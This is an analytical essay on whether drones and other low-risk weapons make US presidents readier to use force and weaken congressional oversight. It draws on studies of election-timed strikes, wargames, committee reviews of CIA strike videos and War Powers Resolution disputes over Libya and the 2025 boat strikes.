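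Strikes did not fall below their usual level in the months after an election, though they should have if the president had merely brought forward strikes planned for the winter. The extra strikes therefore appear to have added to the total, which is some of the best available evidence that a leader used more force rather than just changing the timing.

The comparison with crewed aircraft is harder to interpret. Alfano and colleagues attribute the lack of a rise in crewed strikes to their unpopularity, citing a survey in which people were twice as likely to support drone strikes. But Walsh and Schulzke found that Americans hardly distinguish between the two. If so, a president seeking votes would have had nearly as much to gain from a crewed strike, and something other than popularity must explain the difference. Presidents may have had closer control over drones. Trump gave military commanders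 much of the authority over strikes, including their timing, which could explain the weaker pattern during his presidency.

Drone pilots are as safe in October as in any other month, so the risk to the president's own side didn't change either, but the political reward did. The study therefore suggests that a president with a low-risk weapon will use it more when there is something to gain, but it doesn't measure how many strikes the same president would have ordered if each had put a pilot in danger.

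### Choosing a safer weapon

Political trouble may also affect how a president fights. In the conference paper *Fighting in the War Room*, Chávez and Gannon (2023) examined about 250 American military operations between 1989 and 2021. They ranked the means used in each by political risk, from ground troops (the riskiest) through paramilitary forces, close air support, bombing and cruise missiles to drones. The higher the president's disapproval rating in the month before an operation, the more the operation tended toward the safer, high-technology means. The result held under three ways of scoring the operations, and when they compared operations within the same campaign.

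They suggest three reasons. Advanced weapons put fewer Americans in danger, give the president more direct control, and make it easier to manage what the public sees. Their example of the first is Obama's negotiation over how many troops to leave in Iraq as the 2012 election approached. The commander, General Lloyd Austin, first proposed between 20,000 and 24,000. The White House kept asking for fewer and eventually considered 3,000, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed as "half-baked". Obama ultimately withdrew all the troops.

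Chávez and Gannon also found that operations used riskier means when recent American casualties had been high, which fits less well with the idea that leaders turn to technology to avoid losses. They think this may reflect the need to replace soldiers in campaigns that already relied on troops. They had to leave out strikes by the Central Intelligence Agency, which carried out many of the drone attacks in Pakistan.

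More importantly, every case in their data is an operation that went ahead. The study can show that an unpopular president prefers a cruise missile to a battalion, but not that the president would have left the target alone without the missile. Some of these choices must have reduced the force used. A president who withdraws ground troops and relies on occasional air strikes is fighting a smaller war, though it could last longer.

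### When the enemy shoots down a drone

Leaders who send force more readily don't always end up in more fighting, because that also depends on how the other side responds and whether they retaliate. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

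*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the absence of a crew explains this kind of restraint. Twenty-eight people with military experience formed seven teams of planners. The games took place at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard in autumn 2017, according to War on the Rocks. Each team had 30 minutes to respond after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a drone, and the other three had lost a plane and its crew of four.

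All three teams that had lost a crew recommended military strikes on Katunia, and none of the four that had lost a drone did. Those four preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. But they didn't regard the loss as trivial, and several players worried that doing nothing would invite further attacks.

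Seven teams are very few, but the split would be unlikely by chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed group once in 35 times. Lin-Greenberg also gave a similar scenario to 158 American military officers, who favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had been rescued. The main doubt is whether elected leaders, who have voters to consider, would react as officers do. The CNAS experiment reduces that doubt somewhat, because ordinary Americans responded in much the same way. Only 23 per cent approved of shooting down the enemy's next aircraft after the loss of a drone, compared with 64 per cent after the loss of a crewed aircraft.

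The same restraint may make the other side more willing to shoot. In the CNAS experiment, 72 per cent of the American respondents would have shot down an intruding drone, while 45 per cent would have shot down a crewed aircraft. In both cases the difference was smaller among the Indian respondents and not statistically significant. Drones might therefore lead to more incursions and more shootdowns, with less retaliation after each. If three times as many aircraft were shot down and each loss was a third as likely to provoke a strike, the number of retaliatory strikes would stay the same. Nobody has good enough figures from real crises to say whether the increase in shootdowns outweighs the drop in retaliation.

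Lin-Greenberg's results count against the fear that low-risk weapons must lead to bigger wars, but they support its premise that danger to one's own people changes decisions. The results apply to disputes between states, whereas a militant group in Yemen can rarely shoot down a drone, and the people who order strikes there have less reason to fear its response.

### Civilian deaths as a restraint

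A drone protects its pilot but not the people near its target. Walsh asked 1,248 Americans, recruited online, about planned strikes on training camps in Yemen. One group read about a drone strike that was likely to succeed and would kill no civilians or American troops. The other groups read about a drone strike that would probably fail, a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties, or a drone strike that would kill civilians. Support was lower in all three groups than in the first. It fell least for the strike that would probably fail, more for the raid, and most for the strike that would kill civilians.

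The result surprised Walsh, and it seems at odds with public opinion during earlier wars. Mueller's review of polls from the Second World War to the 1990s suggested that foreign civilian deaths had little influence on American opinion, even though American forces killed far more civilians in Korea and Vietnam than drones have since. Walsh and Schulzke's explanation is that people expect a precise weapon to spare civilians and judge its user more harshly when it does not. In their experiments, respondents who had been led to expect few civilian deaths felt more regret when civilians died, and support fell when planners passed up a chance to reduce the danger to civilians.

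Some evidence suggests that leaders respond to this pressure. Alfano and colleagues found that the rise in strikes before elections came from strikes that killed no civilians and relatively few people overall. Strikes that killed civilians did not become more common. But Walsh's respondents read about the deaths in the story they were given, while voters may never hear about them. If news of civilian deaths seldom reaches the public, it will restrain a president less than these experiments imply.

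### Strikes rose and fell while the risk stayed the same

Walsh and Schulzke's account of the campaign in Pakistan suggests that safety was not the main cause of drone strikes. American forces had used armed drones since 2001, but they carried out only two strikes in Pakistan in 2006 and four in 2007. At that time the rules required them to locate a particular militant leader. In early 2008 the Bush administration allowed strikes on groups of armed men who behaved like militants, even if nobody knew who they were. There were 34 strikes that year, 53 in 2009 and 119 in 2010, then 73 in 2011 and 48 in 2012. Washington tightened its procedures in early 2012, after growing criticism of civilian deaths in Pakistan, but the decline had already begun.

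Drone pilots were equally safe in 2007, 2010 and 2012, so their safety can't explain why the United States fired more often in some of those years than in others. The absence of risk made a long campaign politically possible, but the number of strikes depended heavily on whom the rules allowed the United States to target and what its leaders hoped to gain. Removing the danger to their own people probably makes leaders somewhat readier to order small attacks on enemies who can't easily strike back. The evidence that it makes them readier to start larger wars is much weaker, and in a confrontation with another state, losing a machine rather than a person may give them a reason to hold back.

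## How closely Congress watched the drone campaigns

Members of Congress rarely criticised armed drones in public, even when strikes were frequent. For Good Authority's *Congress keeps quiet on U.S. drone policy* (2017), Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain searched the Congressional Record, the daily log of what members say in each chamber, for mentions of drones. They discarded unrelated statements, such as those about the rules for flying drones inside the United States, then read the rest and classed each as favourable to armed drones, neutral, or meant to restrict them.

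2013 was the only year in which members of Congress made more than 70 restrictive statements. Seventy is about one for every eight members. Kreps and McCain found nine such statements in 2015, although President Obama disclosed that April that a strike had killed two hostages, an American and an Italian.

The peak in 2013 owed a lot to Senator Rand Paul, who spoke for 13 hours to delay John Brennan's confirmation as director of the CIA. Paul wanted the administration to say whether it could kill an American citizen on American soil (Ravert 2026, *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*). Several bills from the same period also dealt with the killing of citizens. In 2011 a strike in Yemen had killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American cleric whom the government accused of inspiring attacks on the United States. Many critics were therefore worried about Americans being targeted, which had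 nothing to do with the safety of drone crews. It is harder to explain why there were only nine statements in 2015, when an American had died. Obama had disclosed the deaths himself and announced investigations, which may have left critics with less to demand.

These counts are an imperfect measure of scrutiny. A restrictive statement shows opposition, but a member can examine a strike closely and approve of it. The Record covers speeches in the two chambers but not committee sessions, where most detailed questioning takes place. A search for drones also misses speeches about "targeted killing" that never mention the aircraft. Most importantly, Kreps and McCain had no crewed campaign to compare with the drone campaign. If members made just as few restrictive statements about similar strikes by piloted jets, the lack of a pilot would not explain the low number.

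Public hearings were rare too. Ravert counts four on drone strikes between 2008 and 2017: two by the House oversight committee in 2010, and one each by the House and Senate judiciary committees in 2013. None led directly to a law. The armed services and intelligence committees, which receive the reports on strikes, held none of the four. In *Targeted Killings and Congressional Oversight* (2012), Zenko complained that the White House had revealed more about the killings in a routine letter to Congress than any committee had in a hearing.

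### Videos at CIA headquarters

Congress did much more of its oversight in private. About once a month, aides from the House and Senate intelligence committees went to CIA headquarters in Virginia to watch videos of recent strikes in Pakistan and Yemen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress zooms in on drone killings* (2012), they also reviewed the intelligence behind the strikes and sometimes read intercepted telephone calls. The committees were notified shortly after every strike. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate committee, had asked for the reviews, and aides had held 28 of them by May 2012. By independent counts, there were roughly 120 strikes in Pakistan in 2010, or about ten for each monthly meeting to cover.

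The committees had done almost none of this before 2009. A former senior CIA official who left that year told the newspaper that the agency informed them of strikes but that no aides ever came to watch the videos. Drone crews were as safe in 2008 as in 2010, so a change in the risk to them can't explain why the committees started looking. Feinstein wanted to know whether the strikes were as precise as the CIA claimed, and became more determined as their number grew. The number of strikes seems to have drawn attention in this case without any American loss, though only after the campaign had been growing for more than a year.

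It is less clear how much the reviews could uncover. One senior aide admitted having no training in reading aerial images, and could only check whether the CIA's description roughly matched the video. According to a New York Times report reprinted in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette in April 2015, aides saw selected strikes and a sample of the supporting intelligence, but not the CIA's internal cables about the attacks and their aftermath. This is a narrower review than the earlier account describes. Feinstein said in 2013 that the strikes typically killed a single-digit number of civilians each year. Organisations that tracked the strikes estimated that, in total, roughly 500 of the some 4,000 people killed were civilians.

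The videos could also correct press errors. After a June 2012 strike killed al-Qaeda's second-in-command, Abu Yahya al-Libi, news organisations quoted local officials as saying that 15 suspected militants had died. Congressional aides said the video showed only al-Libi being killed. But a committee that relies on the CIA for both the footage and its interpretation has little else to check them against. Daniel Rosenthal, a former counterterrorism director at the National Security Council, made this point in the CNAS paper on congressional oversight. Committees received the government's conclusions about civilian deaths but had no formal process for comparing them with the witness interviews that outside groups had collected.

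Congressional officials said their reviews had made the CIA more careful, but they struggled to name anything the agency had changed. Officers may take more care before they fire if they expect someone to watch the video, but the committee's records would not show that effect. An outsider therefore could not tell whether the reviews had made officers more careful or had changed nothing.

Some members used their access to ask for more strikes. In 2013 senior Republicans on both intelligence committees were angry that the CIA had not yet killed Muhanad Mahmoud al-Farekh, an American in al-Qaeda who was hiding in Pakistan. Pakistani forces arrested him the next year, and he faced trial in Brooklyn. The members had scrutinized the CIA by studying a particular case and challenging the agency about it, but their scrutiny would have led to another killing.

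The CIA's earlier secret prisons also complicate the idea that operations escape criticism because they are safe for Americans. Interrogators ran little risk compared with soldiers in battle, yet their treatment of prisoners horrified many members of Congress, and the Senate Intelligence Committee produced a report on the torture. Some of the same CIA officials went on to run the drone programme. According to the Times report, they had learned to cultivate Congress, and the regular briefings and video sessions helped win support that the prisons never had.

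### Which committee gets the report

The armed services committees oversaw the military's drone strikes, and the intelligence committees oversaw the CIA's. Obama wanted to move most CIA strikes to the Pentagon, partly so the government could say more about them. In January 2014 Congress blocked the move with a secret provision in a large spending bill. Senator John McCain protested on the Senate floor after learning of the provision from that morning's Washington Post, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Sen. McCain Blasts Secret Legislation on Drone Policy* records. The Senate passed the spending bill 72 to 26.

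Congress could therefore act forcefully on drones when enough members cared, and in this case its action kept the strikes secret. CIA officials had persuaded members of the intelligence committees that the agency's strikes were more precise than the military's. The committees also wanted to protect their own position. Rosenthal says they competed for information and lobbied the government to keep it from one another, while agencies eagerly answered the committee that oversaw them and put off the others. No member or aide could see every strike in every country, except possibly the congressional leaders and their advisers, who had no time to study them all.

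In *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (2021), Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues regard this division as the main problem. They interviewed current and former officials and congressional staff, and concluded that Congress received a good deal of information about modern military operations but rarely put it together. One former aide recalled working on a large aid package for Pakistan, meant to change its relations with the United States, with committee members who had not been told about the drone programme there.

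An ambush in Niger revealed the same problem, and it is also the best evidence in this section that American deaths attract attention. On 4 October 2017 militants attacked eleven American soldiers travelling with a small Nigerien convoy and killed four of them. McCain, who by then chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he knew very little about the American presence in Niger and threatened to issue subpoenas. Senator Tim Kaine accused the military of hiding the nature of the mission. According to Hathaway and colleagues, the Pentagon had notified Congress of the various operations there, but piece by piece and to different committees. Senators asked what the operations amounted to as a whole only after the soldiers were killed.

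American deaths don't reliably lead to an inquiry. At least 17 Americans died in a counterterrorism operation in the Philippines, some of them in attacks by militants, and CNAS's *The Silence and the Drones* (2012) notes that the press reported the deaths but there was no backlash. The difference might be that four soldiers died in Niger in a single battle, while the deaths in the Philippines were spread over years, but two cases aren't enough to confirm this.

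### Reports required by law

In 2013, Congress began requiring more information about strikes outside the main war zones. Hathaway and colleagues trace the changes through the annual defence authorization acts, which Congress treats as must-pass bills. The years in the table are fiscal years, and Congress usually passes each act in December of the previous calendar year.

| Source of the duty | What the government must report | Who receives it |
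|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2014 | Prompt notice of military operations to kill or capture people outside major war zones, and regular counterterrorism briefings | Armed services and defence spending committees |
| Obama's order of July 2016 | Yearly number of strikes and resulting civilian deaths | The public |
| Defence act for 2017 | The notice above, now within 48 hours | Armed services and defence spending committees |
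| Defence act for 2018 | Yearly report on civilian casualties of US military operations | Armed services and spending committees |
| Defence act for 2020 | Yearly report on strikes outside areas of hostilities, with deaths of combatants and civilians | Congress |

In March 2019, President Trump revoked the requirement for a yearly report in Obama's order. That December, Congress passed a law requiring the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence to produce a similar report together. A legal requirement is harder to remove, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute. In 2021, Hathaway and colleagues still listed both yearly reports required by statute among the main rules for overseeing strikes.

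These rules count against the claim that nothing replaces a lost signal. A committee learns of a drone strike from a notice within 48 hours, even if no American was in danger and no one has complained. But each committee receives only some of the reports. The military's notices go to the armed services committees, reports of CIA strikes go to the intelligence committees, and the foreign relations committees often receive neither. Committee members also don't have to ask questions about the notices they receive.

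Journalists sometimes found what official reports had missed. In August 2021 the military announced that a drone strike in Kabul had killed terrorists. Within days The New York Times reported that the victims were an aid worker and members of his family. The head of Central Command later cited that investigation when he admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, as Kreps and Paul Lushenko recount in Good Authority. Reporters could reach the site because it was in a capital city, but they can rarely reach villages in Pakistan's tribal areas.

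### Close attention to single strikes

Senior officials in the Obama administration spent a lot of time on drones. *Weird Birds* (Schulman 2018), a CNAS working paper, draws on interviews with advisers who had sat in on their meetings. It was normal for a civilian to propose sending a drone to a country, but proposing a particular fighter jet or commando team would have surprised people, because the military made those choices. For strikes outside war zones, an 18-page set of rules specified which committees had to review each proposal and what information they needed.

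Nearly all the advisers, when asked what they most valued in these discussions, first mentioned the time spent on the risk to civilians or the precision of strikes. One called it "a very moral conversation". By contrast, Schulman says, officials discussed force in active war zones, where American troops were at risk, more abstractly. This is the opposite of what one would expect if less danger to one's own side always meant less care.

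But the advisers thought the officials spent their time on the wrong things. They drifted into comparing munitions or asking how much fuel an aircraft had left. They seldom asked whether the strikes were working, how people on the ground saw them, or whether it would be better to do nothing. "Time after time we end up discussing a target," one adviser complained, without a wider debate about where the campaign stood. Officials were therefore paying more attention to individual strikes and less to strategy. Rosenthal saw the same habit in Congress, where members asked who the target was and which weapon killed him, but less often whether the strikes helped terrorist groups recruit.

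When Schulman asked what officials valued about drones, nearly every adviser mentioned that they were cheap, posed little danger to Americans and civilians, or caused little political trouble. Two thought that the lack of danger to crews might make officials overlook other risks. This is direct testimony for the idea that officials are less attentive when action is cheap and safe, but it comes from a few people's impressions, mostly of one administration. Schulman had worked at the White House and the Pentagon under Obama, and warns against generalising from the interviews. One adviser also said that civilian officials may drift into tactical detail whatever the weapon.

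The advisers disagreed about how closely Congress watched the drone campaigns. Several thought members were glad to have drones and content not to oversee their use closely, and one said that officials didn't really have to think about Congress. Others had found some members better informed about drone strikes than about comparable operations. Both accounts could be true if a few members on the relevant committees followed the strikes closely and the rest left oversight to them.

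### A permission that never ran out

When a president has to ask Congress for permission, Congress gets a chance to examine what it is being asked to approve. The 2001 AUMF made such requests largely unnecessary. It lets the president decide whom it covers. In 2001 people understood it to cover al-Qaeda, which had carried out the 11 September attacks, and the Taliban, who had sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan.

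Successive administrations stretched the 2001 authorization for the use of military force to cover al-Qaeda's affiliates and then the Islamic State, and relied on it for strikes in countries such as Somalia and Libya. Because each step built on earlier ones, no president had to return to Congress for a vote on the enlarged campaign. Rosenthal adds that drone strikes can spread to a new country without the visible build-up of a large force.

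Obama asked for a new authorization in his second term, warning that presidents could otherwise wage "perpetual wars all over the world" without democratic debate. Some members of Congress objected that his proposal would unconstitutionally restrict the president, and his administration kept using the 2001 AUMF. In October 2017, Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, tried again to get Congress to update it, although he believed it already covered the fight against the Islamic State. The Trump administration replied that it didn't need a new law, and would accept one only if it had no end date or geographical limits and took effect before Congress repealed the old one. Like the 2001 AUMF, such a law would not have required presidents to return to Congress for approval.

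Congress has had more success repealing authorizations that matter less. In March 2023 the Senate voted to repeal the 1991 authorization for the Gulf War and the 2002 authorization for the invasion of Iraq. The defence act for 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025, repealed both. It did not repeal the 2001 AUMF, on which most of the drone strikes relied. Ravert thinks ending the 2002 authorization may have little practical effect.

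The open-ended law helps explain why Congress seldom debated the drone campaigns, but the lack of debate doesn't show that drones were the reason. Presidents used the same law to keep thousands of soldiers in Afghanistan, where Americans died every year, without needing a new vote.

### Other reasons for the silence

Secrecy, rather than low cost, might explain the low counts from the Congressional Record. The CIA's strikes were officially secret, so members who knew the details couldn't raise them in speeches, and the counts would be low even if the committees were watching closely. But members who wanted to criticise the strikes had plenty of public material to use. McKelvey (2013) found that the number of articles about drone strikes in five leading American publications nearly doubled during the Obama administration. ProPublica's *Stacking Up the Administration's Drone Claims* (2012)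 contrasted the official refusal to acknowledge the programme with the many times current and former officials had discussed it with reporters.

Congress could also overcome secrecy when it used its powers. Between 2010 and 2013 Feinstein wrote three letters asking for the government's legal opinions on the strikes. In early 2013 the committee was allowed to see two of the nine opinions it wanted, according to Airwars. Rosenthal explains that the White House gave way because it feared Congress would hold up Brennan's confirmation. Secrecy accounts for much of the public silence, but it doesn't explain why Congress so rarely applied such pressure, or why the aides who watched the videos found nothing to object to.

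Most Americans supported the strikes in polls, so members of Congress stood to gain few votes by objecting. Some of that support may have come from the absence of American casualties, so this explanation partly overlaps with the argument that risk-free action weakens oversight. But the experiments in the previous section suggest that success and civilian deaths mattered more to people than the safety of the crew.

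Party loyalty only partly explains how Congress responded to drone strikes. Feinstein, a Democrat, defended a Democratic president's strikes. But when 26 members wrote to Obama in June 2012 to question strikes on unidentified men who behaved like militants, all but two were Democrats. Democrats also did not become much more vocal once a Republican was president. Strikes rose sharply in 2017, and by August Kreps and McCain saw little sign that Congress was paying more attention, though a few months are too short for a firm conclusion. In *The Waning of Congressional Expertise in Foreign Policy*, Drezner describes how party division also paralyses Congress and makes it easier for presidents to act alone. That would weaken oversight of ground wars as much as of drone strikes.

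The decline of oversight also began before armed drones existed. *Guarding the Guardians through Oversight* describes the political scientist Linda Fowler's study of hearings held by the Senate's armed services and foreign relations committees from 1947 to 2008. According to War on the Rocks, Fowler found that oversight hearings began to fall in the 1990s. Thousands of American soldiers died in Iraq and Afghanistan, yet Fowler argues that the committees scrutinized those wars far less than earlier large ones. *Where Have All the Experts Gone?* (Drezner and Fowler, 2025) links fewer and shorter committee hearings to fewer opportunities for outside experts to testify on national security.

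Committees were already holding fewer hearings on wars with heavy American losses, which is serious evidence against treating drones as the main cause of the decline. The absence of pilots may not explain why there were few hearings on drone strikes in 2012. However, Anderson, in a notice of Fowler's *Watchdogs on the Hill* (2015), expects readers to doubt that counts of hearings can support such strong conclusions. A writer in War on the Rocks makes the related point that Congress often influences decisions on military intervention informally, which such counts miss. Drones could also have added to a decline that had other causes.

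Hearings in earlier years did not depend on American deaths either. In 2004 the Senate Armed Services Committee held two days of hearings on the abuse of foreign detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Brookings argues that there was never a golden age of oversight, and that Congress has held foreign policy hearings more often in response to a scandal or crisis than as routine monitoring.

### Separating cost from secrecy

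Secret wars with crewed aircraft escaped scrutiny long before drones. Singer argued that politicians who don't have to send condolence letters take war less seriously. The 2012 CNAS reply to him cites the Flying Tigers, American airmen whom President Roosevelt sent to help China against Japan under cover of a private contractor, and the CIA's later air forces in the Congo and for Cuban exiles. It also questions whether Washington chose drones because of the danger to pilots. Yemen and Somalia had little ability to shoot down American planes, and the United States also used crewed aircraft and ships' guns or missiles there. Pakistan's government appeared willing to tolerate drones but not conventional aircraft.

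These examples show that secrecy can keep an operation out of view even when pilots are at risk. They are weaker evidence that danger makes no difference to oversight, because many of the people taking the risk were foreigners or contractors, whose deaths would have done a president less political harm than the deaths of American servicemen.

Ravert compares drones with offensive cyber operations, in which the military breaks into or disrupts an opponent's computer systems. Both move faster than Congress can, usually fall short of what the law counts as war, and don't fall clearly under one committee. In the defence act for 2018, Congress required notice of sensitive cyber operations within 48 hours. Two years later it limited this requirement to operations with a medium or high risk. Ravert concludes that Congress encouraged an aggressive cyber strategy while weakening its own oversight,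 whereas Hathaway and colleagues think only modest gaps remain in the rules. The comparison can't separate the effect of low risk to Americans from the effect of secrecy, since cyber operations endanger no American crews and are nearly always secret. It does show that Congress can set up a reporting system even when no American has died.

A better comparison would change the danger while keeping the secrecy the same. The cases discussed so far differ in both:

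| | Run by the military, later acknowledged | Run by the CIA as covert operations |
|---|---|---|
| Little danger to Americans | Military drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia | Drone strikes in Pakistan |
| Serious danger to Americans | The 2017 raid in Yemen | The 2011 raid that killed bin Laden |

Comparing the 2017 raid with the strikes in Pakistan, for instance, can't separate the two explanations, because the raid was both more dangerous and less secret. The useful comparisons are between cases in the same column. The left-hand column is easier to study, because since the defence act for 2014 the military has had to report raids and drone strikes outside the main war zones to the same committees under the same rules. A researcher with access to those notices could match raids with drone strikes in the same country, against targets of similar importance and with similar reports of civilian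 deaths. They could then count how often members or their staff asked a further question, requested documents or held a briefing.

Suppose the committees followed up 30 of 100 raids but only 10 of 100 drone strikes. That would suggest that danger to Americans matters, but it wouldn't show whether the committees were responding to the danger itself or to actual casualties. If Americans were killed or wounded in 20 of the raids and the committees followed up all 20, then they followed up only 10 of the other 80, or one in eight. That is barely above the one in ten for drone strikes, so casualties would account for nearly all the difference. If the committees instead followed up raids equally often whether or not any Americans were hurt, the presence of American troops would be enough to prompt follow-up.

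## The War Powers Resolution and force without risk to troops

Under one reading of the War Powers Resolution, danger to American troops has a legal effect, whether or not a committee responds to it. The Resolution requires a president to end unauthorized hostilities after 60 days. If "hostilities" covers only fighting in which Americans could get hurt, a president who sends drones against people who can't shoot back has no deadline and doesn't need Congress's permission to continue.

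### How the 60-day limit works

Congress passed the Resolution over President Nixon's veto. Just Security's *Dissecting the Trump Administration’s Effort to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution*, an essay from an online journal of national security law, describes the procedure. A president acting without authority from Congress must report within 48 hours of doing any of the following:

- sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent;
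- sending forces equipped for combat into another country;
- substantially enlarging a force of that kind already there.

Only a report of actual or imminent hostilities starts the 60-day clock. The law also allows a 30-day extension (Druck 2012, *Droning on*).

The limit is unusual because it takes effect when Congress does nothing. The president needs a majority in Congress to continue the operation, so it ends if Congress can't agree.

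The Resolution also originally let Congress stop a war by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass without sending it to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress overrule the executive without the president's signature. Most lawyers now think the concurrent resolution is unconstitutional for the same reason. Congress later set up a fast procedure for joint resolutions, but the president can veto those. The 60-day limit is therefore the only part of the law that can end an operation without a two-thirds majority or a dispute over *Chadha*, and it applies only if the operation counts as hostilities.

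### An undefined word

In its report on the bill, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because it considered the new term somewhat broader. The committee meant the word to cover fighting and also "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired", so long as there was a clear and present danger of armed conflict. The committee's reasoning does not explain why Congress left the definition out of the statute. The drafters may have preferred a term that could cover cases nobody had foreseen. But an undefined term can also be read narrowly, and the executive branch soon offered a narrower meaning.

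In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser told Congress that the department's working definition of hostilities was a situation in which American units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". The department considered hostilities imminent when American forces faced a "serious risk from hostile fire". If an American ship fires a missile at a distant camp whose occupants have only rifles, the law applies under the committee's account because fighting has begun. It probably doesn't apply under the legal adviser's definition, because the two sides haven't exchanged fire and no American is at risk.

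*Just Security* prefers the committee's meaning because Congress passed the law over a veto, and the executive branch, which had opposed the law, put forward the narrower view afterwards. But a later *Just Security* essay, *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution*, concedes that Congress would have had a much stronger case if it had put the explanation in the law. A president's lawyers can answer that members vote on a bill's text, not on a committee's report.

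When members of Congress have sued over possible violations of the Resolution, judges have dismissed the cases without ruling on the merits, according to Druck. Some held that the members had no standing to sue, others that the dispute was political or that Congress had to confront the president first. In practice, the executive branch's interpretation prevails unless Congress acts.

### Libya in 2011

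On 19 March 2011 American forces began attacking targets controlled by Libya's ruler, Muammar Qaddafi, to support a rebellion against him. President Obama promised not to send ground troops. The campaign used cruise missiles, piloted aircraft and, later, Predator drones. It lasted seven months and cost more than a billion dollars, according to *The Legal Legacy of Light-Footprint Warfare* (2016) by Goldsmith and Waxman, two law professors who had served in the Bush administration.

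Obama's lawyers had to answer two questions, and the danger to Americans mattered to both. The first was whether the Constitution let the president start the campaign without Congress's approval. The Justice Department decided that it did, and acknowledged only one possible limit on this power, for "prolonged and substantial military engagements", which would typically expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period.

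The other question was whether the campaign could continue past 60 days. Lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments advised the White House to pull back its offensive operations to comply with the War Powers Resolution. The White House pressed on, and on 28 June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended that decision before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He argued that four features of the campaign, taken together, kept it below the level of hostilities:

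1. The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting NATO in carrying out a United Nations resolution.
2. The exposure of American forces was limited, partly because there were no ground troops.
3. The risk of escalation was limited, again because there were no ground troops.
4. The means were limited to suppressing air defences and to drone strikes on particular targets.

The second and third points depend on the absence of American soldiers. None of the four concerns how many Libyans the strikes killed, though restricting the means would tend to keep that number down. Goldsmith and Waxman accept that some earlier precedents had left small and sporadic uses of force outside the Resolution, but they object that Obama extended those precedents to months of heavy bombing that devastated units of the Libyan army.

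A week before Koh testified, the United States lost a Fire Scout drone helicopter over Libya, and the military concluded that Qaddafi's forces had shot it down. Druck remarks that few people would even know of its loss. If the helicopter had carried a crew, the public would have paid more attention, and Koh would have had much more trouble persuading senators that American forces had little exposure to hostile fire.

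Members of Congress challenged the argument. The Foreign Relations Committee approved a bipartisan text declaring that the operations, including the drone strikes, were hostilities. Several Republican senators told Obama that he had to stop within 60 days, and John Boehner, the Speaker of the House, warned that he was about to break the law. But Obama's interpretation survived, because Congress as a whole never forced him to stop and a judge dismissed a lawsuit by Representative Dennis Kucinich for lack of standing.

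### The argument for the boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the United States began attacking boats whose crews it accused of smuggling drugs, first in the Caribbean and later also in the eastern Pacific. President Trump reported the first strike to Congress two days later, which started the War Powers Resolution's 60-day period. By 2 November American forces had carried out 15 strikes and killed 65 people. The strikes continued after the 60 days ended on 3 November.

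T. Elliot Gaiser, who heads the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told a small group of lawmakers that the strikes were not hostilities. The rest of the executive branch treats his office's advice as binding. *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* (Washington Examiner, 2025) quotes a senior official's reasoning. Even at its broadest, the official said, the law concerned "placing U.S. servicemembers in harm's way". Most of the strikes came from drones launched from ships in international waters, too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American, so the official concluded that the operations did "not rise to the level of 'hostilities'".

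The law's wording and history give this argument some support. All three kinds of report concern American forces entering fighting or a foreign country. Congress passed the law after a war with more than fifty thousand American casualties. Druck cites the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who thought that a decision to go to war, which puts every American in danger, should not rest with one person. If the law exists to protect Americans from wars they never agreed to, a strike that endangers none of them arguably falls outside it. The argument also follows the 1975 definition and one of Koh's four points. But Koh had relied on a combination of facts, while the official relied almost entirely on the safety of American personnel.

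Just Security replies that presidents of both parties have reported strikes as hostilities even when the forces carrying them out faced little danger. Clinton did so after firing cruise missiles at Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, Obama after striking Houthi radar sites in Yemen in 2016, and Trump after attacking the Syrian government in 2017 and 2018. Trump also reported the first boat strike, in September. No combat force had entered another country, so only hostilities could have required that report. Yet in November the administration held that the same kind of attack on the same kind of boat did not count as hostilities.

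This reply shows an inconsistency, but it is weaker evidence about the 60-day limit. The earlier strikes were brief, so no president had to decide whether the limit would end a long campaign of that type. A cautious lawyer may also advise a president to report an attack whether or not the law requires it, and presidents usually avoid saying outright that they have entered hostilities.

The events of 1973 are ambiguous too. Congress was writing the Resolution while Nixon bombed Cambodia against its wishes, so members very likely meant "hostilities" to include airstrikes. Those bombers had crews, however, so the example doesn't show that an air campaign still counts as hostilities when nobody on the attacking side can be hurt.

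The administration denied that the boat strikes were "hostilities", but it told Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with the cartels, meaning a war against armed groups rather than another state, and called their members "unlawful combatants". These positions are hard to reconcile, because the House committee had chosen the word "hostilities" for being broader than "armed conflict". Calling the campaign an armed conflict helped the administration justify killing the crews instead of arresting them, while denying that it was hostilities removed the Resolution's time limit.

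Like the deadline, the fast procedures that let members of Congress force a vote on ending a military operation depend on the word "hostilities". Just Security warns that a president could treat a resolution to end hostilities as having no effect on strikes from a safe distance. Using weapons that protect their users would then weaken these procedures as well as remove the deadline.

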